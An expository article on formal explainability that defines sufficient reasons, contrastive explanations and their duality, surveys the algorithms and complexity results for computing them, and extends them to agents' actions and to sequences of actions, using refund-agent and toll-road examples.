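# What counts as a sufficient justification for an agent's action

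## Justifying an answer and justifying an action

A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of facts that guarantees the decision however the other facts vary. The idea comes from logic. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, who also call such a set an abductive explanation, have applied it mostly to classifiers, which are programs that assign each case a label such as "approve" or "decline". They value it for the guarantee. Many popular methods only estimate which inputs mattered, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) cites an explanation of a bank-loan model that fitted a declined application and an approved one equally well.

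An agent is a program that acts on its surroundings, usually many times in a row, and its actions are harder to justify than a classifier's labels. Someone who challenges an action may want to know whether the agent would have done the same in similar circumstances, whether the action had the result it should have, whether another action would have been better, or whether the agent had checked what it should have. The facts that answer one of these questions may not answer the others.

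### A refund with two grounds

Take a customer-support agent that works under a rule. It may issue a refund if the charge is a duplicate and is eligible for a refund, or if a manager has approved the refund. In the case at hand all three facts hold. As a formula:

permitted = (duplicate AND eligible) OR approved

Three yes-or-no facts make eight possible cases, and the rule permits the refund in five of them. If the manager approved the refund, it is permitted whatever the other two facts are, so {approved} is a sufficient reason. The set {duplicate, eligible} is also sufficient, but {duplicate} alone is not, because the refund is not permitted if the charge was ineligible and the manager said no.

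The general definition, in the form that Marques-Silva gives it, needs only a function f that maps each case to a result, and the actual case v. A set of facts S is sufficient if, for every possible case x,

x agrees with v on all of S ⟹ f(x) = f(v).

Adding facts to a sufficient set never breaks the guarantee, so {approved, duplicate} is also sufficient, even though "duplicate" is unnecessary. A sufficient reason is *minimal* if removing any one fact from it breaks the guarantee. The refund has exactly two minimal sufficient reasons, {approved} and {duplicate, eligible}. In practice, a minimal reason can be much smaller than other sufficient reasons. In one of Marques-Silva's examples, a decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions tests five squares to reach an answer, but two of the five are enough to guarantee it.

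A *minimum* sufficient reason is the one with the fewest elements, here {approved}. A shorter reason isn't necessarily better, and an auditor might well prefer the longer one because it doesn't depend on a manager's discretion.

A *contrastive explanation* instead identifies what would have to be different for the result to change. Formally, it is a set of facts Y such that some possible case x matches v everywhere outside Y and f(x) ≠ f(v). Changing "approved" alone does not block the refund, because the charge is still an eligible duplicate. Both grounds for the refund have to be removed, and the minimal sets of facts to change are {approved, duplicate} and {approved, eligible}.

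A *necessary fact* belongs to every sufficient reason. The refund has none, since its two minimal sufficient reasons share no facts. If no manager had approved it, {duplicate, eligible} would have been the only minimal sufficient reason, and both of its facts would have been necessary. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) proves that for yes-or-no facts, flipping any single necessary fact changes the decision. The paper also reserves the word "because" for decisions with only one minimal sufficient reason. On that usage, one cannot say without qualification that the refund is permitted because a manager approved it, but one can say that it would be permitted even if the manager had refused, because the charge is an eligible duplicate.

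Calling a fact "necessary" to a decision is a weaker claim than it sounds, because the decision may survive if that fact changes along with another. Darwiche and Hirth give the rule "(X and Y and Z) or (neither X nor Y, but Z)". When all three facts hold, each is necessary, and changing any one of them alone reverses the decision. If X and Y both change, the decision stays the same but the reason for it changes.

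Authors use different terms for these sets. Darwiche and Hirth reserve "sufficient reason" for the minimal sets, as does *Sufficient Reasons*, a documentation page for the explanation library PyXAI. Marques-Silva calls the non-minimal sets "weak". More confusingly, *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) uses "necessary reason" for a minimal contrastive explanation. By that definition, the refund has two necessary reasons, although it has no necessary fact. The term makes sense because the refund stays permitted only if at least one fact in each of those two sets remains true.

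Whether a reason is sufficient also depends on which cases count as possible. Suppose the company's system marks a charge "eligible" only after confirming that it is a duplicate. Then every eligible charge is a duplicate, and {eligible} is a sufficient reason on its own. Marques-Silva treats such input constraints as a separate research topic. They matter a good deal for agents, because what an agent does now limits what can be true later.

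### How the two kinds of explanation fit together

The list of sufficient reasons for the refund and the list of its contrastive explanations determine each other. One set *hits* another if they share an element. The table gives the element that each pair shares.

| | {approved, duplicate} | {approved, eligible} |
|---|---|---|
| **{approved}** | approved | approved |
| **{duplicate, eligible}** | duplicate | eligible |

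No cell is empty, so every sufficient reason hits every contrastive explanation. Each sufficient reason is also minimal. For example, removing "eligible" from {duplicate, eligible} leaves a set that misses {approved, eligible}. No other minimal set hits both contrastive explanations, because a set without "approved" needs both "duplicate" and "eligible". Conversely, the minimal sets that hit both sufficient reasons, {approved} and {duplicate, eligible}, are exactly the two contrastive explanations.

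Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that this always happens, building on Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faults. The argument is short enough to give here:

1. Suppose a sufficient set S missed some contrastive set Y altogether. Then one could change the result by altering only facts in Y, with all of S still in place. That contradicts the sufficiency of S, so S must hit every contrastive set.
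2. Now suppose a set S hits every contrastive set but is not sufficient. Then some possible case agrees with the actual one on S and has a different result. The facts on which the two cases differ form a contrastive set that S misses, which is again a contradiction.

A set of facts is a sufficient reason exactly when it contains at least one fact from every contrastive explanation, and it is minimal exactly when no proper subset does the same. A fact is necessary exactly when it forms a contrastive explanation by itself, because every sufficient reason then has to contain it. It follows, as Marques-Silva notes, that a fact appears in some minimal sufficient reason if and only if it appears in some minimal contrastive explanation. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) describes using this duality to find a minimum sufficient reason by collecting contrastive examples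 and computing the smallest set that contains a fact from each, which often takes less computation than a direct search.

The proof works for any f whose result depends on the facts, not only for classifiers. That result can be "the agent issues the refund" or "the refund is better than every alternative", so the framework also applies to actions.

### What an action adds

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a), a number that scores each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. The agent's *policy*, written π(a | s), is its rule for picking actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy produces a *trajectory*, the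 record s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁ and so on. If we leave the rewards aside, the probability of a trajectory is

p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The agent controls the π terms, and the environment determines the rest. Many agents observe only part of the state, so their policies depend on the history of observations and actions instead of the full state.

To compare actions one needs the *action value*, the expected total reward of taking action a now and following the policy afterwards:

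Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten customers who report a duplicate charge to the refund agent are right. A correct refund is worth 10, a mistaken one −50, looking up the charge −1, and turning down a false claim 0. With γ = 1, refunding immediately has the value 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Looking up the charge first, then refunding only if the claim checks out, has the value −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If the agent's policy is to refund on any report, the report guarantees the refund and so is a sufficient reason for it in the earlier sense, even though looking up the charge first is the better action.

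A classifier's label is usually right or wrong, but several actions can be equally good. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of how agents learn from reward, uses a corridor of three cells with an exit at each end, where only the bottom exit gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of γ = 1, going up and going down from the middle cell are both worth 1, because an agent that goes up can still turn round. With γ = 0.9, going down is worth 0.9 and going up about 0.73. Whether "down" is the only best action or one of two therefore depends on the discount factor the designer chose. With γ = 1, nobody can prove that the agent had to go down, and a justification shouldn't require such a proof.

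Actions in the corridor also have delayed effects, since the agent receives the reward only at the exit. An explanation that covers only the current step leaves out the reward that makes the step worth taking.

An agent's action can also affect what it sees next. A loan classifier's decision on one applicant does not change the next application, but in the trajectory formula each new state depends on the last action. The survey describes an intermediate case, the contextual bandit, in which an agent earns a reward for each choice but its choices don't affect the next situation. An advertising system that picks one advert per page view is an example. Most agents do affect their next situation; for example, an agent that looks up a charge then sees the charge record, and one that refunds it sees a confirmation. So when we let "the other facts" vary, the facts at later steps must be ones that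 could have followed from what the agent did.

Finally, the agent could have held off. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) takes from cognitive science a distinction between *pragmatic* actions, which advance the task, and *epistemic* actions, which improve the basis for a later choice. Turning one face of a Rubik's Cube is pragmatic, while rotating the whole cube to see the far side is epistemic because it reveals more of the puzzle without changing it. Instead of committing now, the refund agent can likewise ask the customer a question, search the records or put the case to a manager. Doing nothing is also a choice, and can need as much support as acting.

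In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview for the AAAI conference of 2026, Baier, Keane and colleagues argue that methods built for classifiers don't fully explain an agent's actions. Early research on explainable AI, shaped by a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, concentrated on systems that make one decision at a time. Its tools can show which features influenced a particular action when a neural network serves as the policy, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences.

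Baier and colleagues list three things that may need explaining: the sequence of decisions, the algorithm that produced it, and the environment in which the agent acts. They also point to problems that don't arise in classification. An agent often plans first and acts later, and in between something may happen that its model of the world left out. If the agent then changes its plan, somebody will want to know why. Explaining is also an action, so the agent has to choose when to do it.

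The overview surveys scattered subfields and argues for unifying them, so it does not test how badly the older methods fail. Its central complaint looks right but is easy to overstate. At a single step, a deterministic policy maps states to actions just as a classifier maps cases to labels, so the definitions from the refund example apply unchanged and give true answers. However, those answers only tell us whether the agent would have acted the same way.

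### What the facts can guarantee

A sufficient reason for X is a set of facts that, when held fixed, ensures X still holds however the other facts vary. For a classifier, the only natural candidate for X is the label, but for an agent there are at least five.

| X | What the fixed facts guarantee in the refund case |
|---|---|
| The same action | The agent issues the refund |
| The same sequence of actions | The agent looks up the charge, refunds it and then notifies the customer |
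| An outcome | The customer has the money within a week |
| Superiority over the alternatives | The refund has an action value at least as high as that of anything else the agent could do |
| Satisfaction of a requirement | The company's rule permits the refund |

X determines what has to vary. When X is the same action, the rest of the agent's present state or history has to vary. When X is an outcome, the things that vary include later events, such as how the customer's bank behaves. When X is superiority, they include every unsettled fact that bears on the value of any option.

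Researchers have worked on both ends of this range. *STACHE* (2025), a method for explaining learned policies, takes the action as its X. It maps the region of states around the present one in which the policy keeps choosing the same action, and finds the nearest states in which the policy chooses differently. These closely resemble the sufficient reason and the contrastive explanation, but use a neighbourhood of states instead of a list of fixed facts. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026) works with whole runs of a system that may never halt, and defines a reason as a set of events along the run. The set can be infinite, but a minimal one always has a description that eventually repeats, so it can be written down.

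One of the five guarantees can easily hold without another. A badly built agent might issue a refund whenever a customer's message contains the word "duplicate". The word is sufficient to make the agent act, but it doesn't affect whether the rule permits the refund. A manager's approval is sufficient for permission, but it doesn't make this agent act. A permitted refund can also be a poor choice, for instance if a replacement would have pleased the customer more at a lower cost. Even the best available action can fail, as when the bank rejects the transfer.

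Sameness of action is the weakest of the five as a defence. An agent that refunds everyone takes the same action whatever the facts are, so the empty set is a sufficient reason for its action. No reason could be shorter, so by this measure an agent that ignores its input entirely has the most compact explanation.

Chance also complicates the pattern. If a policy picks actions at random, as agents built on large language models commonly do when they sample their output, there may be no set of facts that guarantees a particular action. A natural fix is to require that X hold with high probability instead of always. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) sets out both strict and probabilistic versions of sufficient and contrastive reasons. It also distinguishes *local* reasons, which concern one case, from *global* reasons, which name features that determine the result in every case, whatever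 values those features take. For the refund rule, {approved} is sufficient locally, but the only global reason is all three facts together, because the decision depends on the other two when approval is missing.

### Explaining an action and justifying it

An explanation describes why the agent acted as it did, while a justification shows that the action met a standard, such as being permitted or being best. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, similarly treats a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents* (2013) gives the example of a supplier that misses a deadline and says that its own supplier hasn't delivered the parts, which explains the delay but may not excuse it.

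Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes "normative" reasons, which favour an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, from "motivating" reasons, which the person acting takes to favour it and is guided by. Both kinds can be outweighed. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) uses the stock case of someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and comes across a drowning child. The promise is still a reason to go to dinner, but the child's danger outweighs it. A sufficient reason in the logical sense can't be outweighed, because it guarantees the result whatever the other facts are. To turn an ordinary reason into a sufficient one, you have to add the facts that rule out any weightier reason on the other side, and for actions the list of those facts can be long.

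The refund rule hides this distinction because it can be read as company policy or as a description of how the agent chooses its actions. As policy, it sets a standard under which {approved} or {duplicate, eligible} justifies the refund. As a description, it makes the same two sets explanations of the refund. The justifications and explanations coincide only if the agent really follows the rule, which somebody has to check. An agent that reacts to the word "duplicate" may refund a charge that happens to be an eligible duplicate. The rule then justifies the refund, but the agent didn't act on that justification.

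Choosing the standard is separate from meeting it. An agent trained to maximise reward can always say that its action had the highest action value, but Knoks and Slavkovik call "it maximized the reward" uninformative as a justification. They object partly because a reward is a single number, whereas the reasons people give, such as promises and harms, come in different kinds. The objection is fair if the agent cites only the number, but weaker if the agent names the facts that make one action's value higher than another's. Even a complete account of those facts inherits any flaws in the reward function.

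"Justified" also has a stricter sense, which depends on how the agent came to act as well as on what it did. In an example from Knoks and Slavkovik, someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds correctly, but someone who makes the same donation because most doctors have brown eyes does not. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies a related test to software agents, one that doesn't require guessing at motives. A refund can be permitted, correct in every detail and successful, and still count as unsupported if the agent had not established the required facts before paying it.

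## Minimal sufficient reasons for a single output

The refund rule has only eight cases, so a person can find its sufficient reasons by hand. A classifier with thirty yes-or-no features has more than a billion cases, so finding its sufficient reasons takes an algorithm.

### From prime implicants to explanations

In logic, an *implicant* of a formula is a combination of facts that makes the formula true. An implicant is *prime* if, once you drop any of its facts, the remaining facts no longer make the formula true. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) used prime implicants to explain classifiers that calculate the probability of a "yes" and answer "yes" if it is above a threshold. Such a classifier assigns a yes or a no to every combination of features, so they compiled it into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that gives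 the same answers, and extracted the prime implicants from that.

One of their classifiers decides university admissions from four features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and having good grades. An applicant with all four gets in, and the decision has three minimal sufficient reasons: {work, grades}, {work, first-time, exam} and {first-time, exam, grades}.

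Darwiche and Hirth later distinguished a classifier's prime implicants, which describe it in general, from sufficient reasons, which must also be true of the case at hand. They also defined the *complete reason* for a decision, which joins all its minimal sufficient reasons with "or". For the refund, it is "approved, or both duplicate and eligible". A complete reason gives no ground priority over another, but it can be very large. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) reports that a decision tree's answer for one picture of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 minimal sufficient reasons, some of them very different from each other.

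Compiling can also take a lot of time and memory, since the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) avoided compiling in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. They wrote the classifier as a set of constraints and sent one query at a time to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying the constraints or proves that none exist. This works for any classifier that can be written in the solver's language, including a neural network.

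### Deleting features one at a time

Their algorithm for a minimal reason is a greedy deletion procedure, which *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) traces back at least to Chinneck and Dravnieks:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value. This set is trivially sufficient.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value.
3. Ask the solver for an input that agrees with all the features still fixed but gets a different output.
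4. If no such input exists, leave the feature free. If one does, fix the feature again and keep it for good.
5. Repeat until every feature has had one turn.

Suppose the algorithm tries the refund facts in the order approved, duplicate, eligible. It can free "approved", because the charge is still an eligible duplicate. It can't then free "duplicate", because the rule forbids a refund without a duplicate or an approval. It can't free "eligible" either, so it returns {duplicate, eligible}. In the order duplicate, eligible, approved, it frees the first two and returns {approved}.

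One pass is enough to make the result minimal. The algorithm keeps a feature only if freeing it would let the output change. At that point, every feature in the final set is still fixed, and perhaps some others too. Fixing fewer features cannot prevent that change, so freeing any feature in the final set would also let the output change.

The result is not always a minimum reason, because the algorithm never goes back to a feature it has freed. Once it has freed "approved", for example, it can no longer reach the reason {approved}.

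On images, the order in which the algorithm tries to free pixels affects which explanation it finds. Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, in 784-pixel images. When the algorithm worked from the top left corner to the bottom right, it freed the top of the image and kept pixels at the bottom. Those pixels guarantee the network's answer but give a person little idea why the network chose it. Freeing the pixels far from the centre first produced a different, equally valid explanation.

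Ideally the algorithm would free the unimportant features first. But Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that choosing that order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal. The order can still be used to state a preference. An auditor who distrusts managers' discretion can put "approved" first, and will get a reason that doesn't rely on that feature whenever one exists.

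Minimum reasons take much longer to compute than minimal ones. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, Ignatiev and colleagues needed an average of 0.06 seconds to find a minimal reason and 2.89 seconds to find a minimum one. The minimum reasons averaged 9.4 features, compared with 11.4 for the minimal ones. The search for minimum reasons ran out of time on three of their twelve small datasets, and on the digits it found none within an hour. They doubted that the shorter reasons were worth the extra time, and a reduction of two features gives little reason to disagree.

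### How hard the search is

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) works out how the difficulty differs among three types of classifier: decision trees, perceptrons (which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold) and multilayer networks (which stack many such units).

| | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
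|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the work grows moderately with the size of the problem. For an NP-complete problem, one can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. A fast method for one such problem would give fast methods for all of them, but most researchers believe that none exists (P ≠ NP). For a coNP-complete problem, a single counterexample shows that the answer is no, but ruling out all counterexamples seems to take a long search. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still. Here, they involve searching through candidate sets when even checking one candidate is coNP-complete.

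Deletion runs the check in the first row of the table once per feature, so its running time depends on how long that check takes. The check is fast for a decision tree, so a minimal reason is easy to compute, although a minimum one (with the fewest features possible) is not. For a multilayer network, each check may be slow.

Perceptrons are easy because their features don't interact. The refund rule happens to be one, if we count each true fact as 1:

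2 × approved + duplicate + eligible ≥ 2

One can find a minimum reason by ranking the features by how much each contributes to the present answer, then fixing them from the top until the remaining features cannot change that answer. "Approved" contributes 2, which reaches the threshold alone.

These are worst-case results, which Barceló and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. Darwiche and Ji's algorithm for finding shortest sufficient reasons looked quite efficient in their experiments, even though the general problem is hard. Another approach is to relax the requirements on a reason. For boosted trees, which add up the scores of many decision trees, even checking a reason is coNP-complete, so PyXAI offers "tree-specific" reasons that are easier to calculate.

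When a decision has billions of minimal reasons, one might want to rank features by how many reasons each appears in. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) shows that for decision trees, checking whether a feature appears in any minimal reason is fast, but counting the reasons that contain it is #P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest solution-counting problems.

### Sufficient with high probability

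Exact reasons are often too long to help anyone. In the digit experiments they contained 64% of the pixels on average. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, studied a weaker requirement, in which the output only has to persist with probability δ when the free features vary at random. In the notation used for exact reasons, S is δ-sufficient if

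P( f(x) = f(v) | x agrees with v on S ) ≥ δ

Suppose each free fact in the refund case is equally likely to be true or false. Fixing "duplicate" does not guarantee that the refund is permitted, but it is permitted in three of the four remaining cases, so {duplicate} is δ-sufficient for δ = 0.75.

This makes reasons shorter but no easier to find. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, when δ is at least ½ and less than 1, deciding whether a δ-sufficient set of a given size exists is NP^PP-complete. The NP part comes from searching through possible sets, and the PP part comes from checking what share of the inputs matching each set keep the output.

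Random sampling deals with the second difficulty, provided that errors on sets very close to the threshold are acceptable. The first difficulty remains even with sampling. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and α is any number above 0. This rules out nearly every useful guarantee, because returning all d features is already within a factor of d whenever the smallest set is non-empty. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that approximation is hard for decision trees too.

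Deletion can also fail, and *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives a small tree on which it does. The rule "true unless exactly two of the three facts hold" behaves the same way. Suppose all three facts hold and δ = 5/8.

| Number of facts fixed | Share of matching cases that keep the output |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
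| 0 | 5/8 |

The deletion algorithm starts with all three facts fixed. Freeing any one of them lowers the share to 1/2, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm keeps all three and stops, even though fixing none of them would have met the threshold. The proof that one pass gives a minimal reason assumed that once the share falls below the threshold, freeing more facts never brings it back up, but here freeing all three does.

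Arenas and colleagues prove that if δ is part of the input, no polynomial-time algorithm finds even a minimal δ-sufficient reason for every decision tree, unless P = NP. They also identify easier cases, such as monotone trees, in which changing a feature from "no" to "yes" never turns a positive answer negative.

*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* changes the definition so that deletion works again. The new definition limits the probability that a random input both matches S and gets a different output, which never rises as more features are fixed. However, this probability can be low merely because few inputs match S. In the example above, the probability that an input matches two fixed facts and gets a different output is only 1/8, yet half of the inputs that match those facts get a different output.

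### Measuring sufficiency in text

For text, one can skip the proof and measure how a model's confidence changes when part of the input is missing. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built a benchmark of seven datasets, including film reviews and factual claims, in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They call such a passage a *rationale*, and they score the rationales that a model's explanation picks out in two ways:

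sufficiency = probability on the full text − probability on the rationale alone

comprehensiveness = probability on the full text − probability on the text without the rationale

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both use the probability of the label the model originally predicted. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on a whole review, 0.85 on the rationale alone and 0.30 on the review without the rationale. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Despite the name, a *low* sufficiency score is good because it means the rationale alone nearly preserves the prediction, while a high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the rest of the text can't replace the rationale. A negative score means that removing text raised the label's probability.

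LIME chooses words by fitting a simple model to a classifier's behaviour near one input. On the film reviews, its chosen words scored 0.093 for sufficiency and 0.187 for comprehensiveness, averaged over several rationale lengths. Randomly chosen words scored 0.330 and 0.058, so the measures can be used to distinguish a sensible selection from a random one.

A good ERASER score does not establish that a rationale is a sufficient reason. The score only tests removing the remaining text, whereas a sufficient reason has to hold however that text varies. The model in the example gives a probability of 0.85 when shown only the rationale, but it might change its label if the next sentence said that the praise was sarcastic. A sufficient reason, however, does not constrain confidence. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that the standard definition requires only that the predicted class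 stay the same. With two classes, the probability could fall from 0.90 to 0.51 without violating this definition.

The scores are also easy to inflate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a procedure that detects which of the benchmark's three kinds of input the model is reading and adjusts the model's confidence accordingly. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's performance on the task. DeYoung and colleagues had presented their measures as a starting point and said the best way to measure faithfulness was an open question.

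### Which inputs may vary

The gaming works because texts with holes in them look different from ordinary texts. This illustrates the main objection to all these methods, which is that the result depends on which variations of the input are allowed, and many of them are unrealistic. The deletion algorithm accepts any combination of values as a counterexample. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) mentions the rule that men cannot be pregnant. If a medical classifier treats a pregnant man differently, the algorithm may keep a pregnant patient's sex in the explanation only to rule out that impossible case. Probabilistic reasons have the same weakness. Wäldchen and colleagues let every free feature vary independently and uniformly, so for an image, most of the probability falls on noise.

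One reply is to add background knowledge. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) writes it as a formula φ and counts only inputs that satisfy φ. The duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations still holds. Since φ only removes cases, every set that was sufficient before remains so, and some of its facts may become redundant. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* argues that this isn't enough when some facts determine others, because the explanations then depend on each other. It compares explanations by the cases they cover, and also considers reasons that need to hold only across a sample of cases. These are much easier to compute but aren't guaranteed to hold outside the sample.

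Another reply is to restrict the domain to inputs close to the actual one. Recent work on neural networks typically lets each free pixel change by at most a small amount ε. This suits the available software, which researchers built to check whether small disturbances can fool a network, but it weakens the claim that the fixed pixels are sufficient. A free pixel may still strongly affect the output if it changes by more than ε. For almost any input, even the empty set is sufficient if ε is small enough.

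The objection is correct that "sufficient" has no definite meaning until someone says what may vary. The choice still isn't arbitrary, because the two possible mistakes have different consequences. Allowing too much to vary may make the reason longer than necessary, but its guarantee still covers every real case, whereas allowing too little may produce a short reason that fails on a real input. Constraints answer the objection well where people can write them down and check them, as in a database of charges. The objection remains largely unanswered for photographs and emails, because nobody has a formula for what makes them realistic.

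### Larger networks

The networks in the 2018 digit experiments had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units. Methods from 2025 and 2026 handle far larger networks, mostly by replacing exact checks with conservative approximations that take less computation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a simplified version of the network and refines it step by step, yet still produces a reason that is provably sufficient and minimal.

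*FAME* frees many features at once. Features that are harmless to free one by one may not be harmless together. In the refund case, one can free "approved" or "duplicate", but not both. *FAME* therefore computes an upper limit on how far each feature could push the network towards another label, and frees a group only if their combined push is too small to change the answer. On one network that reads traffic signs, its reasons averaged 322 features and took 7.4 seconds to compute, compared with 338 features and 185 seconds for VeriX+, the best earlier method. After a final step to make the reasons minimal, they were shorter than those of VeriX+ on three of the four networks and longer on the other (333 features against 313), though still much faster to compute. These results don't fully support Boumazouza and colleagues' description of their explanations as consistently smaller. They also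 report the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, compute explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of units. At that size, the solver often runs out of time. When it does, ordinary deletion has to keep the feature being tested, so the explanation fills up with pixels that may not matter. For one digit and a network of about 230,000 units, the explanation covered a large part of the image. De Palma and colleagues instead sort the pixels into those that are provably safe to free, those for which the solver found a change that alters the label, and those whose status is unknown. For the same digit, the second group was small and showed a recognisable way to turn the digit into another one. The guarantee still requires fixing the unknown pixels along with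 the second group, so a sufficient reason computed at this scale may be far from minimal.

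## Conditions that fix a policy's action or sequence of actions

A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, so greedy deletion can find a minimal sufficient reason for any single action, just as it does for a classifier's label. A sequence of actions is harder to explain because each action changes the state in which the agent chooses the next one. A guarantee about the fifth action, for example, must account for the effects of the first four.

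Two research groups extended sufficient reasons to sequences of actions in 2023. One looked for facts about the starting state that determine every action the agent takes. The other allowed a reason to include facts from any state the agent visits along the way.

### Reasons in the starting state

In *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux study policies that a neural network has learned for classical planning problems. A state gives a value to each variable, such as where a driver is and whether she has cash. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which set certain variables to new values and leave the rest unchanged. Nothing happens by chance. A user wants to know why the policy recommends a particular sequence of n actions.

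A *partial state* z gives values to only some of the variables, and a full state *completes* z if it agrees with z on all of those. Let πⁿ(s) be the first n actions that the policy π takes from state s. Then z is a sufficient reason for the sequence a₁, …, aₙ if, for every state s,

s completes z ⟹ πⁿ(s) = a₁, …, aₙ.

This is the definition for classifiers with a whole sequence in place of the label.

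The obvious way to test a candidate z is to encode n copies of the policy network in one set of constraints, link them through the effects of the actions, and use a solver to check whether any completion of z changes the action at some step. Selvey and colleagues call this the naive algorithm. Each extra action adds another copy, so the queries soon become too large to solve.

Their main theorem breaks the query into pieces. Start with z₁ = z. To get z₂, write the effects of a₁ over z₁, so that any variable the action sets takes its new value and everything else stays as it was, known or unknown. Carry on in the same way through the sequence. Theorem 1 then states that

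z is a sufficient reason for a₁, …, aₙ ⟺ for every i, zᵢ is a sufficient reason for aᵢ alone.

One direction is easy. If every zᵢ guarantees its action aᵢ, then an agent that starts in any completion of z takes a₁, reaches a completion of z₂, takes a₂, and so on to the end.

Conversely, if the step-by-step check fails, then z does not guarantee the whole sequence. If i is the first step at which zᵢ fails to guarantee aᵢ, then the policy chooses a different action in some state that completes zᵢ. This matters only if the agent can reach that state from a starting state that completes z, and Selvey and colleagues prove that it always can. The proof works backwards from that state, undoing each action's effects and restoring its preconditions, until it reaches a starting state that completes z.

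The theorem and its proof rely on each action having the same effects wherever the agent takes it. If an action's effects varied between states, nobody could apply it to a partial state that doesn't determine which effects occur.

The algorithm is greedy deletion with an inner loop:

1. Start from the full starting state, and carry it forward to get z₁, …, zₙ.
2. Remove one variable from z₁ and ask the solver whether z₁ still guarantees a₁. If so, remove the variable from z₂ and check a₂, and continue along the sequence.
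3. If a check fails, put the variable back everywhere.
4. If the checks succeed up to an action that overwrites the variable, stop early and leave it out. From that point on, its value is the same whether or not anyone knew it at the start.
5. Repeat for every variable.

With m variables and n actions, this takes at most on the order of n × m solver calls, and each call contains only one copy of the network. Explaining a sequence therefore takes no more computation per action than explaining a single action.

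### The toll road

Selvey and colleagues illustrate this with Yvette, who is driving to a holiday on the far side of a toll road. She can pay cash at the gate or buy a weekly pass online, which is expensive unless she expects to use the road several times in a week. It is a sunny Friday, and she is at home with neither cash nor a pass. Her policy has four rules, and she follows the first that applies:

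1. If she has passed the toll gate, or has a pass or some cash, drive towards the destination.
2. If she is not at the cash machine, drive there.
3. If it is sunny, withdraw cash.
4. Buy a pass online.

She therefore drives to the cash machine, withdraws money, drives to the gate, pays and drives on. The table shows how the deletion algorithm handles the main facts of her starting state.

| Fact removed | What the policy might then do | Result |
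|---|---|---|
| It is Friday | The same five actions | Leave it out |
| It is sunny | At the cash machine in the rain, buy a pass online | Keep it |
| She has no cash | Set off for the destination at once | Keep it |
| She has no pass | Set off for the destination at once | Keep it |
| She is at home | If already at the cash machine, skip the first drive | Keep it |

The weather is part of the reason for these actions, which should make Yvette suspicious. On a rainy day, the policy would send her to the cash machine and then have her buy a pass online, which she could have done from home. Nobody could learn this from the sunny trip, because all five of its actions are sensible.

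Explaining the first action would not have revealed the dependence on the sun either. She drives to the cash machine whatever the weather, so a minimal reason for that action omits the sun. The dependence appears only at the second action, and the algorithm traces it back to a fact about the morning she left home.

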